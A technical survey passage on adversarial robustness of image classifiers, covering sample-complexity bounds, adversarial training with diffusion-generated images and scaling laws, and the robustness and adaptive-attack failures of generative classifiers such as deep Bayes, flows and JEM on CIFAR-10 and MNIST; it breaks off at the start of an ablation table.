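Adversarially trained networks often resist attacks on the training images but not on new ones. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, trained a CIFAR-10 network that, under attack, classified nearly all its training images correctly but only 47% of the test images. It classified about 87% of clean test images correctly, so the failure was mainly in robustness.

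They explain the gap with a model simple enough to analyse in full. The model has two equally common classes, labelled +1 and −1, and each input has d features. Inputs of class y follow a Gaussian with mean yθ and standard deviation σ in every direction. The vector θ has length √d, so a typical feature has a mean of size 1. The noise σ can be as large as a constant times d^(1/4), so a single feature gives little information about the class.

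One labelled example is enough to classify new inputs with at most 1% error. The classifier multiplies the example by its label to get a weight vector w, then labels a new input x by the sign of the inner product ⟨w, x⟩. This works because the signal adds up over all the features to about d, the number of features, while the noise mostly cancels.

An attacker who can change every feature by ε can stop the noise in the weights from cancelling. The worst change lowers the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, and the noise accounts for about 0.8·ε·d·σ of that. When σ is near d^(1/4), the attack lowers the score by more than the signal raises it once ε is well above d^(−1/4). Averaging n examples divides the noise by √n, so the defender needs on the order of ε²σ² examples, or ε²√d for this σ. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so √d is about 55.

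Schmidt and colleagues prove that no method can do much better. With fewer than a constant times ε²√d / log d examples, any learning algorithm has an expected robust error close to 1/2, no better than always giving the same answer. The number of extra examples needed depends on the data. If every feature is either −1 or +1, a classifier can remove small changes by rounding each feature first, and then needs no more examples than an ordinary classifier. Schmidt and colleagues think this explains why researchers made faster progress on MNIST, whose pixels are almost all black or white.

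Training for longer can widen the gap. In robust overfitting, test accuracy under attack falls while the training loss keeps improving and clean accuracy holds steady. Leslie Rice and colleagues studied this in 2020 and reached 53.42% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by stopping training early.

Adding real images helps much more. Gowal and colleagues cite one network that scored 57.14% when trained on CIFAR-10 alone and 65.87% when trained with additional images from the 80 Million Tiny Images collection. But the curators withdrew that collection because it contained offensive pictures, and many problems have no comparable collection.

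### The procedure

The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Train a generative model on the original training set, which for CIFAR-10 has 50,000 images.
2. Draw new images from it, usually millions, and store them.
3. Label each image, either with the class requested from the generator or with the prediction of an ordinary classifier.
4. Optionally, discard images whose labels look doubtful.
5. Fill each training batch with real and generated images in a fixed proportion, attack all of them, and update the network on the results.

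Gowal and colleagues write the goal of the last step as

min over θ of α · E_real [ max L(θ, x + δ, y) ] + (1 − α) · E_gen [ max L(θ, x + δ, ŷ) ],

where both maxima run over the allowed changes δ, ŷ is the label of a generated image, and α is the weight on real data. At α = 1 this is ordinary adversarial training.

Most recent work uses a recipe that Zekai Wang and colleagues published in 2023. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) lists its settings. The recipe attacks each training image with ten steps of PGD, so an update takes about nine times as much computation as in ordinary training. The network's final weights are a running average of its weights over training. The loss, TRADES, is the usual loss on the clean image plus β times the largest difference an attack can produce between the predictions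 for the clean and the altered image. Raising β generally increases robustness but lowers clean accuracy, and the recipe uses β = 5.

### Labels from the generator or from a classifier

Images from a class-conditional generator come already labelled, because the engineer chooses the class before sampling the image. If the engineer chooses classes according to their frequencies p(y), each pair of image and label is a sample from p(x|y) p(y). By Bayes' rule this equals p(y|x) p(x), so the label is a random sample from the generator's posterior p(y|x) for that image. Among images whose posterior is 0.8 cat and 0.2 dog, about one in five is labelled dog.

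Training an ordinary classifier on enough generated input-label pairs distils the generator's posterior into the classifier, as GenLabel does. Unlike GenLabel, this method doesn't require evaluating a density, so it also works with a GAN.

Gowal and colleagues instead generate images without specifying a class and pseudo-label them with an ordinary, non-robust classifier. The generator is therefore used only for p(x), and the labels come from a discriminative model. This classifier is 95.68% accurate on the CIFAR-10 test set. If its error rate were the same on generated images, about 43,000 labels in a million would be wrong, which is nearly as many as there are real training images (50,000).

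A wrong label does more harm in adversarial training than in ordinary training. The network has to give the same answer everywhere within 8/255 of the image, so one wrong label teaches an error across that whole region. Scattered errors matter less when many correctly labelled images lie nearby, but generating more images does not average out consistent errors, such as when a teacher model always labels one kind of dog as a cat.

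A generator may produce an image that doesn't match the requested class, which a classifier would detect, while a classifier may mislabel an image that was generated correctly. Discarding images whose requested class differs from the classifier's prediction would remove many errors of both kinds, but it would also remove ambiguous images near the class boundaries, which may be among the most informative.

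### When generated images can help

Gowal and colleagues give conditions under which a classifier trained on generated images would be as robust as one trained on unlimited real images. They assume that an attacker cannot turn a realistic image of one class into a realistic image of another. A network of limited capacity would then reach this robustness if the pseudo-labels are correct on every realistic image and the generator's distribution matches the real one.

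With unlimited capacity, the generator no longer has to match the real distribution, but it must have some chance of producing images in every region where real ones occur. It must also never produce an unrealistic image that is an adversarial example for the labelling classifier, because the image's label would contradict those of nearby realistic images. They consider such images unlikely, because even deliberate attacks with access only to a classifier's outputs need thousands of queries to find an adversarial example.

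These weaker conditions suggest that even a very poor generator could help. To test this, they fitted a single Gaussian to the 5,000 training images of each CIFAR-10 class and drew 100,000 samples per class, with no filtering. Although the samples are extremely blurry, training on batches of 80% real images and 20% Gaussian samples raised a network's robust accuracy from 54.44% to 55.37%. Every share of real images from 50% to 90% helped, while smaller shares lowered robustness, as expected for a network with limited capacity.

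A gain of 0.93 points is small, but Gowal and colleagues note that other established improvements, such as TRADES, give similar gains. The result also shows that images can be useful for training without looking real.

Generated images cannot avoid the lower bound that Schmidt and colleagues proved. Training a generator on n examples and then a classifier on its output is a learning algorithm that uses n examples, so the bound applies to the whole procedure. In their Gaussian model, drawing a million samples from the fitted densities and averaging them returns the original average plus a little noise. When generated images help, the classifier must have been using its real images inefficiently, and the generator must have learned something from them that the classifier did not.

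### Better generators and more images

Gowal and colleagues compared four deep generators and found that a diffusion model's samples covered the real data best. With 100 million of these samples, their largest network reached 66.10% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, slightly above the 65.87% from additional real images. Its clean accuracy was lower, at 88.74% compared with 91.10%. Smaller networks were less robust with the same 100 million images. RobustBench lists a small one at 58.50% and a medium one at 63.38%.

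Vikash Sehwag and colleagues explored the same idea in *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models* (2022). They call the generator's output a proxy distribution, a learned stand-in for the real data distribution. Their best network on the leaderboard was trained on 10 million generated images and has a robust accuracy of 62.79%.

In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023), Wang and colleagues switched to a newer diffusion model. Their large network reached 70.69% robust accuracy with 50 million generated images, 4.6 points more than Gowal and colleagues had achieved with the same architecture and 100 million images. Their medium network reached 67.31% with 20 million images, while Gowal and colleagues had reached 63.38% with 100 million.

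In *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, Huang, Chen and Lin collect results for different amounts of data. The table gives percentages on CIFAR-10 at a limit of 8/255. WRN stands for wide residual network and ViT for vision transformer. The numbers after WRN are the network's depth and width. An epoch is 50,000 images, the size of the original training set.

| Network | Generated images | Epochs | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Robust accuracy with feature alignment |
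|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-34-10 | None | 200 | 84.62 | 55.27 | 57.71 |
| WRN-28-10 | 1 million | 400 | 91.12 | 63.35 | 64.09 |
| WRN-28-10 | 1 million | 800 | 91.43 | 63.96 | – |
| WRN-28-10 | 20 million | 2,400 | 92.44 | 67.31 | 67.86 |
| ViT-B/2 | 20 million | 500 | 92.21 | 66.41 | 67.68 |
| ViT-B/2 | 50 million | 2,000 | 94.35 | 71.31 | 72.03 |
| WRN-70-16 | 50 million | 2,000 | 93.25 | 70.69 | – |

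The first million images add the most, about eight points. Going from 1 million to 20 million adds 3.35 points in the longer of the two WRN-28-10 runs, or about 0.8 points per doubling. This overstates the effect of quantity, because the 20-million-image run also trained three times as long. The transformer gains almost five points between 20 and 50 million images, but also with four times the training.

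With generated data, adversarial training also lowers accuracy on clean images by less. Bunzel reports that an ordinary WRN-28-10 is 96.0% accurate, so the robust version trained with 20 million generated images is 3.6 points less accurate. The slightly deeper network trained without generated images is only 84.62% accurate.

### Aligning features with the diffusion model

The last column of the table shows a second way to use the same diffusion model. While the classifier trains, a frozen copy of the diffusion model also processes each clean image with a little noise added. An extra loss term pushes the classifier's features for the attacked image to point in the same direction as the diffusion model's intermediate activations. A small learned network maps between the two sets of features. The diffusion model isn't needed after training, so prediction needs no extra computation.

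Alignment improved every network that Huang and colleagues tried. It added 2.4 points of robust accuracy without generated images and 0.5 to 1.3 points with them. It still helped alongside 50 million generated images, which suggests that the classifier does not learn everything useful in the diffusion model from those images, at least within this amount of training.

The benefit of alignment seems to depend on generative training. Replacing the diffusion model with a similar network trained to classify noisy images lowered robust accuracy with 1 million generated images from 64.09% to 62.62%, which is worse than using no alignment. A classifier built directly on the diffusion model's encoder reached 55.76% after adversarial training, compared with 57.71% for an aligned WRN-34-10, and each epoch took 1.35 times as long.

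Both uses also improve robustness on ImageNet, where the attack limit is 4/255. Huang and colleagues started from networks pretrained on other images and added 4 million generated images, about three times the size of the original training set. Generated images raised the robust accuracy of ConvNeXt-B, a convolutional network, from 49.40% to 54.34%, and adding alignment raised it to 56.42%. For ViT-B/16, the same steps raised robust accuracy from 51.62% to 54.88% and then to 55.53%. However, generated images alone lowered ViT-B/16's accuracy under an ℓ2 attack, which it had not been trained against.

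### Scaling laws and the plateau near 90%

Bartoldson and colleagues tested how much this approach could improve with more data and computation. They trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on up to 100 million generated images. Each network saw almost all of its images only once. They measured image quality by FID, which compares the mean and covariance of a standard network's features on real and generated images and is 0 when these match perfectly. They varied the generator and its number of denoising steps to produce datasets with FIDs from 1.65 to 35.54.

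They fitted the loss under attack with the formula

L = A / N^a + B / D^b + E,

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training images, and A, B, E, a and b are fitted constants. E is the loss that remains however large the network and dataset become. Both B and E grow as image quality falls, so poor images make additional data less valuable and also lower the best achievable result. With good images, the fit recommends increasing the network and the dataset at about the same rate. With the worst images, most of the extra computation should go into a larger network.

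By this standard, Wang and colleagues' network was too large for its data. With the same training computation, a network less than a third as large reached 71.59%, about one percentage point more than theirs. Halving the network from its optimal size requires only about 10% more training computation, which is worthwhile for anyone who has to run the classifier many times.

Their largest network trained on 300 million distinct generated images and reached 73.71% robust accuracy and 93.68% accuracy on clean images. Another network trained only on generated images and reached 71.7% robust accuracy, above the previous record. Its generator was trained on the real training set, so the generated images already contained much of the information the classifier needed.

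The fitted law also predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90%, even with unlimited images of perfect quality. Reaching that accuracy would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, which Bartoldson and colleagues estimate as roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best GPUs available in 2024. Their record run used slightly more than 10²¹ operations, so the prediction extrapolates across almost nine orders of magnitude. It also assumes wide residual networks and the same training method, so a better method could reach that accuracy much sooner.

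To find out why the curve levels off, the researchers looked at the 2,629 test images that their best network misclassified under attack. Three members of the team and GPT-4 tried to classify the altered images. The three people got about 64% right on average, and GPT-4 got 44% right. The people scored about 25 percentage points higher on the unaltered originals.

The researchers judged 727 of the altered images invalid, meaning that the labelled object was no longer recognisable. In about 39% of these, the network and most of the people gave the same wrong answer, because the attack had made the image look like another class. If people could identify all the images the network got right, their accuracy on the full attacked test set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted plateau.

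That agreement is suggestive, but three raters from the research team are a small sample, and some of their errors also occurred on the original images. More fundamentally, the invalid images contradict Gowal and colleagues' assumption that an attacker's allowed changes cannot turn a realistic image of one class into a realistic image of another. On images this small, a perturbation of 8/255 sometimes changes the correct label, and a classifier that gives the new label is marked wrong. With the invalid images removed, the record network's robust accuracy rises from 73.71% to 79.49%.

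### Higher scores since 2024

The leaderboard's highest AutoAttack score, the 75.28% that Bunzel reports, belongs to *MeanSparse* (2024), which modifies the already trained network of Bartoldson and colleagues rather than training a better one. It blocks small variations around the average value of each feature, which also disturbs the gradients that attacks rely on. When an attack substitutes a usable gradient for the blocking step, RobustBench gives the robust accuracy as 73.10%, slightly below that of the unmodified network.

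A transformer has since achieved a higher score with ordinary adversarial training. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, a 2025 conference paper by Wu, Song and colleagues, reports 74.97% accuracy under AutoAttack and 95.76% on clean images. They used the images that Wang and colleagues had generated and trained for 10,000 epochs, or 500 million image presentations, the same number as in the record run of Bartoldson and colleagues. RobustBench does not list this model, and *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) still gives 74% as the state of the art.

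The result suggests that the number of different images is not the main constraint at this scale. A smaller transformer rose from 71.31% to 72.52% when Wu and colleagues trained it three times as long without generating new images.

### How much generated data to mix in

The best proportion of generated images depends on how good they are. Gowal and colleagues found 20% best in their Gaussian test. Wang and colleagues found 80% best for wide residual networks with a modern diffusion model, and Bartoldson and colleagues used seven generated images for every real one.

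Wu and colleagues varied the proportion for a transformer trained for 1,000 epochs with 50 million generated images available. These are robust accuracies under a 40-step PGD attack, which is somewhat weaker than AutoAttack:

| Share of generated images | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 56.85% | 77.16% |
| 10% | 62.63% | 88.89% |
| 50% | 71.29% | 93.28% |
| 80% | 73.52% | 94.17% |
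| 90% | 73.77% | 94.40% |
| 100% | 73.56% | 94.41% |

With no generated images, the network sees each real image 1,000 times and overfits badly. With 90% generated images, it sees each real image about 100 times and most generated ones about once. The differences between 80%, 90% and 100% are too small to matter on a test set of 10,000 images, where sampling error is about 0.4 points. Someone with a similarly good generator can choose any share in that range, but using few or no generated images reduces accuracy far more.

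Shidani, Farghly and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Real Data*, derive an optimal proportion of generated data for non-adversarial training. They treat generated data as moving the model towards the generator's distribution. This makes the model less sensitive to which examples are in a small real sample, but it introduces an error that grows with the distance between the generated and real distributions. Test error therefore falls and then rises as the share of generated data increases. If the two distributions match exactly, the optimum is to use generated data alone.

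In the regression problem they analyse in detail, the best number of generated examples grows more slowly than the number of real ones, increasing only about sixfold when the number of real examples increases tenfold. The results of Wu and colleagues fit the general pattern, with a good generator and an optimum close to 100%, but this theory is not a reliable source of exact proportions for adversarial training.

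### Diminishing returns and easy images

Generated images also help networks with certified robustness. The networks that Brau and colleagues survey limit how quickly any class score can change with the input, so the top class's lead gives a radius within which no attack can succeed. They report that certified accuracy rises steadily with the number of generated images, by up to 8% in some cases. They also cite Bernd Prach and Christoph Lampert, who measured a gain of about 5% on CIFAR-10 for each doubling of the training set. Each further gain requires twice as much additional data as the last, so they doubt that this can continue indefinitely.

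Robustness also improves slowly with larger collections of real images. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 models trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images and found that ten times as much data lowered the success rate of attacks by only about 3 points. Their attacks include masks, corruptions and changes of style rather than small pixel changes, so the figure is not directly comparable with the CIFAR-10 results. Some models trained on smaller, carefully selected collections were more robust than models trained on much larger ones.

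It is less clear which property of generated images makes them useful. Wang and colleagues and Bartoldson and colleagues credit image quality, and there is substantial evidence for this. A WRN-28-10 trained with a million generated images reached 55.37% when the images were Gaussian blurs and 63.35% when they came from a modern diffusion model, although the training recipes also differed. Bartoldson and colleagues kept the recipe fixed and found that images with a lower FID gave a lower loss.

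Huang and colleagues suspect that image quality may not be the most important factor. They cite Kai Hu and colleagues, who observed that diffusion images are easier to classify than the real images they imitate. A generator that favours typical examples produces fewer images near the boundaries between classes. Typical images are easier to label correctly, and the region around each one is less likely to overlap with another class, so the network can more easily learn to assign one label throughout that region.

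Their measurements are consistent with this. A network adversarially trained on real images alone needed 14 independent directions in its features to keep 99% of its clean accuracy, while one trained with generated images added needed 11. This shows that generated images lead to simpler features, but not that easier images cause the gain in robustness. Comparing datasets with the same FID but different shares of hard images would test that directly.

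## Predicting with likelihood and energy models

A generative classifier uses its learned density for every prediction, whereas a classifier trained on generated images no longer needs the generator after training. Before diffusion models became the usual choice, researchers built generative classifiers from variational autoencoders, flows and energy-based models, partly because they hoped these classifiers would resist adversarial attacks.

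### Why a density might stop an attack

An ordinary classifier only has to separate the training examples, so its decision boundary can run anywhere in the empty space between them, even very close to real images. To make a generative classifier label a cat as a dog, an attacker has to make the image more probable as a dog than as a cat. If the densities are accurate, the attacker can do this in two ways. One is to make the image look more like a dog, which takes a large and visible change. The other is to make it improbable under both classes, like the reading x = 10 in the sensor example, but then the system can reject it because p(x) is low.

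The off-manifold conjecture is that adversarial examples are improbable because they lie outside the manifold, the thin region of input space where real data occur. Gilmer and colleagues challenged this conjecture with a sphere task, in which they found errors at points on the spheres themselves, where the true density is the same as for any ordinary input.

Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models*, reply that a detector uses the model's density, so the true density doesn't settle the question. If the model gives an input too little density under the correct class, and little under the other classes too, the total is low and the detector rejects the input. The attack goes unnoticed only where the model gives the wrong class a density in the usual range.

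They then construct an example in which this happens to a nearly perfect model. Class 0 lies almost entirely in a thin shell just outside a ball of radius 1, with a small share λ₁ inside the ball. Class 1 lies almost entirely in a distant shell, with a much smaller share λ₂ inside the ball. The model describes class 1 perfectly but spreads class 0 evenly over the ball and the thin shell. In high dimensions this is a tiny error, because nearly all of their combined volume is in the thin shell.

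Suppose there are 3,072 features, as in a CIFAR-10 image, and the thin shell is 0.01 thick, with λ₁ = 10⁻⁴ and λ₂ = 10⁻⁸. The ball and shell together have 1.01³⁰⁷², or about 2 × 10¹³, times the volume of the ball alone. Inside the ball, class 0 is truly 10,000 times as probable as class 1, but under the model class 1 is about 190,000 times as probable as class 0. Almost half of all inputs are class 0 points in the thin shell, and an attacker can push any of them into the ball with a change of at most 0.01. This change raises the model's p(x) by a factor of about 190,000, so a detector that flags low densities accepts the result.

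The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the usual measure of error for a density, is only about 0.001 nats in this example (a nat is 1.44 bits). A small KL divergence therefore cannot guarantee that a detector will catch adversarial examples. Experiments are needed to find out whether photographs have this geometry.

### Deep Bayes and its rejection rules

Li and colleagues built their classifier, deep Bayes, from a variational autoencoder, which describes each input by a short vector z of hidden variables. In their most robust design, one decoder produces the image from z and another produces the label:

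p(x, z, y) = p(z) p(y|z) p(x|z).

The classifier scores a class y by sampling ten vectors z from an encoder q(z|x, y) and taking the log of the average of p(x, z, y) / q(z|x, y) over the ten. A softmax over the scores gives the posterior.

Besides rejecting inputs with a low p(x), they tried two other rules. One rejects an input if its joint probability with the predicted class, p(x, y), is unusually low for that class. The other rejects an input if its predicted class probabilities differ too much from the average for training inputs of the same class.

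On MNIST, with pixel values from 0 to 1 and a limit of 0.3 per pixel, PGD reduced the accuracy of the most robust design to 29.7% and that of three other generative designs to between 2.3% and 7.4%. A version of the attack with momentum reduced the most robust design to 5.0%. The adversarially trained MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues kept more than 89% accuracy against the strongest attacks they tried. By its developers' own figures, then, deep Bayes was more robust than ordinary classifiers but far less so than the adversarially trained network.

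Two of the designs classified fewer than half of clean CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, so Li and colleagues tested pixel-based models on only two of the ten classes, airplanes and frogs. For all ten classes, they applied the generative classifier to the features of a pretrained discriminative network. This combination had about 90% accuracy on clean images and was more robust than the network alone.

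They also checked for gradient masking. On MNIST, accuracy was 79.0% under an attack that estimated gradients from the model's outputs and 29.7% under PGD, which uses the true gradients. If the true gradients were useless, PGD should have been the weaker attack, so they concluded that masking was unlikely. Attacking the classifier and the detector together lowered the detection rate but also fooled the classifier less often.

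### How deep Bayes failed

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, got past all thirteen published defences they attacked, including deep Bayes. Random changes with a few thousand restarts lowered deep Bayes's MNIST accuracy below 50%. This worked because the scores were very noisy. With only ten random vectors per class, the model misclassified even an unaltered image 5% to 10% of the time, so an attacker could resubmit an image until the model got it wrong.

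They then compared the terms of the score and found that only the label decoder's term, p(y|z), mattered. The image reconstruction terms hardly differed between classes. In effect, the prediction came from a network that outputs class probabilities, much as in a discriminative classifier, and the density contributed little.

They aimed PGD at this one term and averaged over 100 random vectors instead of ten. Accuracy fell below 5% on MNIST, with a perturbation limit of 0.3, and on CIFAR-10, with a limit of 8/255. The detector based on class probabilities was the best of the three, but it caught only 20% of these attacks on MNIST and 10% on CIFAR-10, even though the attack wasn't designed to evade it.

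To beat the detector as well, the researchers altered each CIFAR-10 image until its pretrained features matched those of a real image from another class. Everything computed from the features then looked normal, and the attack succeeded every time. On MNIST, similar attacks worked 90% of the time, and 100% once they held the random draws constant. These results refuted the original robustness claim for these models, although the gradient check had suggested that the evaluation was sound.

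### Analysis by synthesis on MNIST

*Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (Schott, Rauber and colleagues, 2018) presents analysis by synthesis, a method that learns a separate distribution of images for each digit. To classify an image, it searches within each class for the hidden vector whose decoded image best matches the input. It tries thousands of random vectors, then improves the best match with tens of optimisation steps. The resulting fit gives a bound on log p(x|y), and the method predicts the class with the best score.

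Schott and colleagues derive bounds on the model's robustness, and a simplified case shows how a density can provide them. Suppose the score depends only on the distance d from the input to the nearest image that a class can produce. A change of length ε can alter each distance by at most ε. The correct class y therefore keeps its lead over a rival c as long as

ε < (d_c − d_y) / 2.

If an image of a 7 is at Euclidean distance 3 from the nearest 7 the model can generate and 6 from the nearest 1 it can generate, no change shorter than 1.5 can turn it into a 1. This guarantee protects much less against an ℓ∞ attacker, because changing all 784 pixels of an MNIST image by 0.3 gives a change of Euclidean length 8.4. The argument also assumes that the search always finds the nearest image.

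They tested the model thoroughly by the standards of the time. Besides attacks that use gradients, scores, decisions or a substitute model, they designed one that exploits the model's structure and one that changes as few pixels as possible. They measured how large a change each attack needed, and report state-of-the-art robustness on MNIST whether the change is measured by the number of pixels, ℓ2 or ℓ∞. As expected from the argument for densities, most adversarial examples had changed so much that they lay near the point where a person would hesitate between the two digits.

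The result has held up better than that of deep Bayes. Fetaya and colleagues call it an existence proof that generative classifiers can be very robust, while Tramèr and colleagues leave open whether their attacks would carry over to it. But the result covers only MNIST, and the search decodes thousands of vectors for each of the ten classes, so one prediction takes tens of thousands of decodings, compared with 100 for deep Bayes.

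### Robust on digits, broken on photographs

Fetaya and colleagues tested whether such robustness extends to photographs. They used flows, which compute p(x|y) exactly, so loose bounds and random scores could not affect the results. Their detector rejected images with low p(x). Its threshold accepted all real test images on MNIST and 78.6% on CIFAR-10.

They used two attacks. The Carlini–Wagner attack uses gradients to find a small change that fools the classifier. The boundary attack uses only the model's decisions. It starts from an image the model already assigns to another class and moves that image towards the original while keeping it misclassified. To fool the detector too, they treated "not an image" as an extra class and started from a real image of the target class. The table gives the percentage of attacks that fooled one of their flows without being detected, within an ℓ2 distance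 of 1.5 on MNIST and 33/255 on CIFAR-10.

| Attack | Target | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner | Classifier only | 0% | 0% |
| Carlini–Wagner | Classifier and detector | 17% | 6% |
| Boundary | Classifier only | 43% | 67% |
| Boundary | Classifier and detector | 0% | 100% |

Fetaya and colleagues conclude that their MNIST models are robust and that robustness breaks down completely on CIFAR-10. The results clearly support the conclusion about CIFAR-10, but the one about MNIST is too generous, since an attacker can choose whichever attack works best, and the simpler boundary attack succeeded 43% of the time. The table also shows that relying on one attack can be misleading, since someone who had run only Carlini–Wagner would have thought the CIFAR-10 model safer than the MNIST one.

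To explain the difference, they averaged pairs of real images from different classes in varying proportions, as mixup does, to trace a path from one image to the other. On MNIST, the density fell between the two images, and only 0.5% of the paths stayed above the detection threshold throughout. On CIFAR-10, the averaged images had slightly higher density than the real ones, and every path stayed above the threshold. The boundary attack follows such paths, so on CIFAR-10 it never enters a region that the detector rejects.

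### What a label is worth in bits

One cause is the training objective. Maximum likelihood rewards a model for giving the training data a high probability, which is the same as encoding the data in few bits. The cost of an image and its label splits into two parts:

−log p(x, y) = −log p(x) − log p(y|x).

The CIFAR-10 flow trained only for likelihood needed 3.47 bits per pixel value, or about 10,660 bits for an image's 3,072 values. The label of one of ten equally common classes carries log₂ 10 = 3.3 bits, so a model that ignores the classes loses at most 3.3 bits, or 0.03% of the total. This is 0.001 bits per pixel value, too little to show in a result given to two decimal places.

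Confident mistakes are penalised more heavily. A model that gives the right class a probability of one in a thousand loses 10 bits, so separating the classes sharply brings a small gain and some risk. Trained this way, the CIFAR-10 flow classified only 56.8% of images correctly, while the MNIST flow reached 96.9%. The MNIST images, padded to 1,024 pixels, took about 970 bits each to encode, so the label's share of the total was eleven times as large as for CIFAR-10.

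The obvious remedy is to give the classification loss more weight. When Fetaya and colleagues multiplied its weight relative to the likelihood by the number of pixel values, accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose to 83.2%. The negative log-likelihood also rose, to 3.54 bits per pixel value. This is an increase of about 215 bits per image, 65 times the information in the label, so the model is clearly worse when judged by likelihood.

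The same arithmetic undermines the rejection rule based on p(x, y). With ten classes, a classifier gives one class 99.999% probability if log p(x, y) is only 13.8 nats (20 bits) higher for that class than for any other. (The published figure of "about 6" uses base-10 logarithms.) Log-likelihoods differ by much more than 13.8 nats between ordinary images. Even a confident and accurate model therefore assigns a wrongly labelled photograph a p(x, y) no lower than that of many correctly labelled ones.

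Fetaya and colleagues also separated the difficulty of classifying images from that of modelling them by replacing the black backgrounds of MNIST digits with greyscale CIFAR-10 photographs. A flow still classified 98% of these images correctly, but it needed 4.58 bits per pixel to encode them, more than for CIFAR-10 itself. It again assigned averages of two such images as high a probability as real ones. The failure on photographs thus comes from the large amount of detail unrelated to the class rather than from classes that are hard to tell apart. An autoregressive model behaved similarly, so the problem isn't specific to flows.

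### Reading a density from a classifier's scores

The joint energy-based model (JEM) starts from the other end, with a network that already classifies well. Will Grathwohl and colleagues introduced it in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model* (2019). Adding the same number to every class score f(x)[y] leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, so ordinary training doesn't use the overall level of the scores. JEM uses it to represent the density:

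p(x, y) = exp(f(x)[y]) / Z and p(x) = Σ exp(f(x)[y]) / Z,

where the sum runs over the classes and Z is an unknown constant, the same for every input. Two inputs with scores of (2, 0) and (12, 10) both get a probability of 0.88 for the leading class, but p(x) is about 22,000 times as high for the second. As *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) points out, this requires no change to the network's architecture.

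*JEM++* (2021) describes the usual training objective, which is to maximise log p(x, y), the sum of log p(y|x) and log p(x). The log p(y|x) term is the ordinary classification loss. For log p(x), training lowers the energy of real images and raises the energy of images drawn from the model. An image's energy is −log Σ exp(f(x)[y]). To draw an image, one starts from random noise and repeatedly takes a small step towards lower energy, adding a little noise each time.

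This sampling often produces samples too poor to balance the real images in the update, so training diverges and has to start again, as Sustek (2023) explains in *Stabilized training of joint energy-based models and their practical applications*. Yang, Ye and colleagues (2021), in *Generative Max-Mahalanobis Classifiers for Image Classification, Generation and More*, replaced the scores with distances. Each class has a fixed centre in the network's feature space, and an input's energy for that class is proportional to the squared distance between its features and the centre. They report more stable training and considerably better robustness than JEM.

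JEM itself gives little protection. *Your Classifier Can Do More* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a 20-step PGD attack. Accuracy was 0.06% for an ordinary network, 7.28% for JEM, 42.46% for a more recent variant called SADA-JEM, and 55.08% for standard adversarial training, which trains directly on attacked images. Learning p(x) this way improves robustness somewhat, but neither JEM nor SADA-JEM matched adversarial training.

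### Adding adversarial training to the density

Adversarial training can also shape the density. In 2020, Xuwang Yin and colleagues trained one detector per class to give high scores to real images of that class and low scores to images of other classes, even when those images were perturbed to raise their scores. The classifier picks the class whose detector gives the highest score, and rejects the input if that score is too low. They reported 55% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10.

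Tramèr and colleagues expected this defence to survive because it was simple and its developers had designed a sensible attack. But that attack only raised the highest score among the wrong classes, so it could raise the correct class's score just as much and leave the decision unchanged. Tramèr and colleagues instead targeted each wrong class in turn and maximised its lead over all the other classes. Robust accuracy fell to 37%, which is lower than ordinary adversarial training achieves.

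*Generative Robust Classification* (Yin, 2022) returned to the idea with smaller networks. The method treats each detector's output d_k(x) as the log of p(x|k) up to an unknown constant, and learns a correction for each class. The corrections were tiny and raised clean accuracy only from 88.12% to 88.15%. Treating the output as a density is hard to justify, however. Without the attack, the best possible detector would give the log of the ratio between p(x|k) and the average density of the other classes, which is what a discriminative classifier learns when it separates one class from the rest.

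Yin compared the detectors with an adversarially trained softmax classifier of similar capacity. Under an ℓ2 attack of size 0.5, the detectors were 72.27% accurate and the softmax classifier 70.17%, although the detectors were trained on perturbations of 0.3 and the softmax classifier on 0.5. The softmax classifier was more accurate on clean images, at 90.83%, and under small attacks. The detectors' advantage grew with attack size, which Yin attributes to more meaningful features.

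A weak attack could produce the same pattern. Yin cites the attack of Tramèr and colleagues, but the published formula only raises the score of each wrong class, without comparing it with the score of the correct class. Tramèr and colleagues had identified this omission as the flaw in the 2020 evaluation. If the experiments followed the formula, a better attack could well lower the 72.27%. Yin also used the test set to decide when to stop training, so a two-point lead is weak evidence whichever attack was used.

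Jiang and colleagues combined JEM with adversarial training in a method called EB-JDAT, which jointly models clean images, attacked versions of them, and the labels. For each training image, it searches for a similar-looking image with high energy, then updates the network to lower that energy to the clean image's level. The result is an ordinary network that predicts in a single pass.

An early version of the paper reports 92.28% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 64.76% under AutoAttack. The current version reports 90.39% clean accuracy and 68.76% robust accuracy. Its introduction describes the 68.76% as accuracy under AutoAttack, but its results table lists that number under 20-step PGD and gives 66.12% for AutoAttack. The AutoAttack figure in the table is the one to compare with other models, and it falls between the 63.35% that the same architecture reached with a million generated images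 and the 67.31% it reached with 20 million. Jiang and colleagues didn't design an attack specifically for their model, but its predictions involve no randomness or search, so AutoAttack is a more reliable test here than standard attacks were for deep Bayes.

Their measurements also bear on the off-manifold conjecture. An attack changed an image's energy by an average of 10.18 in an ordinary network, 5.93 in JEM, 1.46 in an adversarially trained network and 0.89 in EB-JDAT. In the most robust models, then, attacked images are about as probable as clean ones, so a detector based on p(x) would barely separate them.

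Jiang and colleagues also removed parts of the training objective one at a time, in a version built on JEM++. The last column gives the FID of the generated images (lower is better).

| Training objective | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack | FID |
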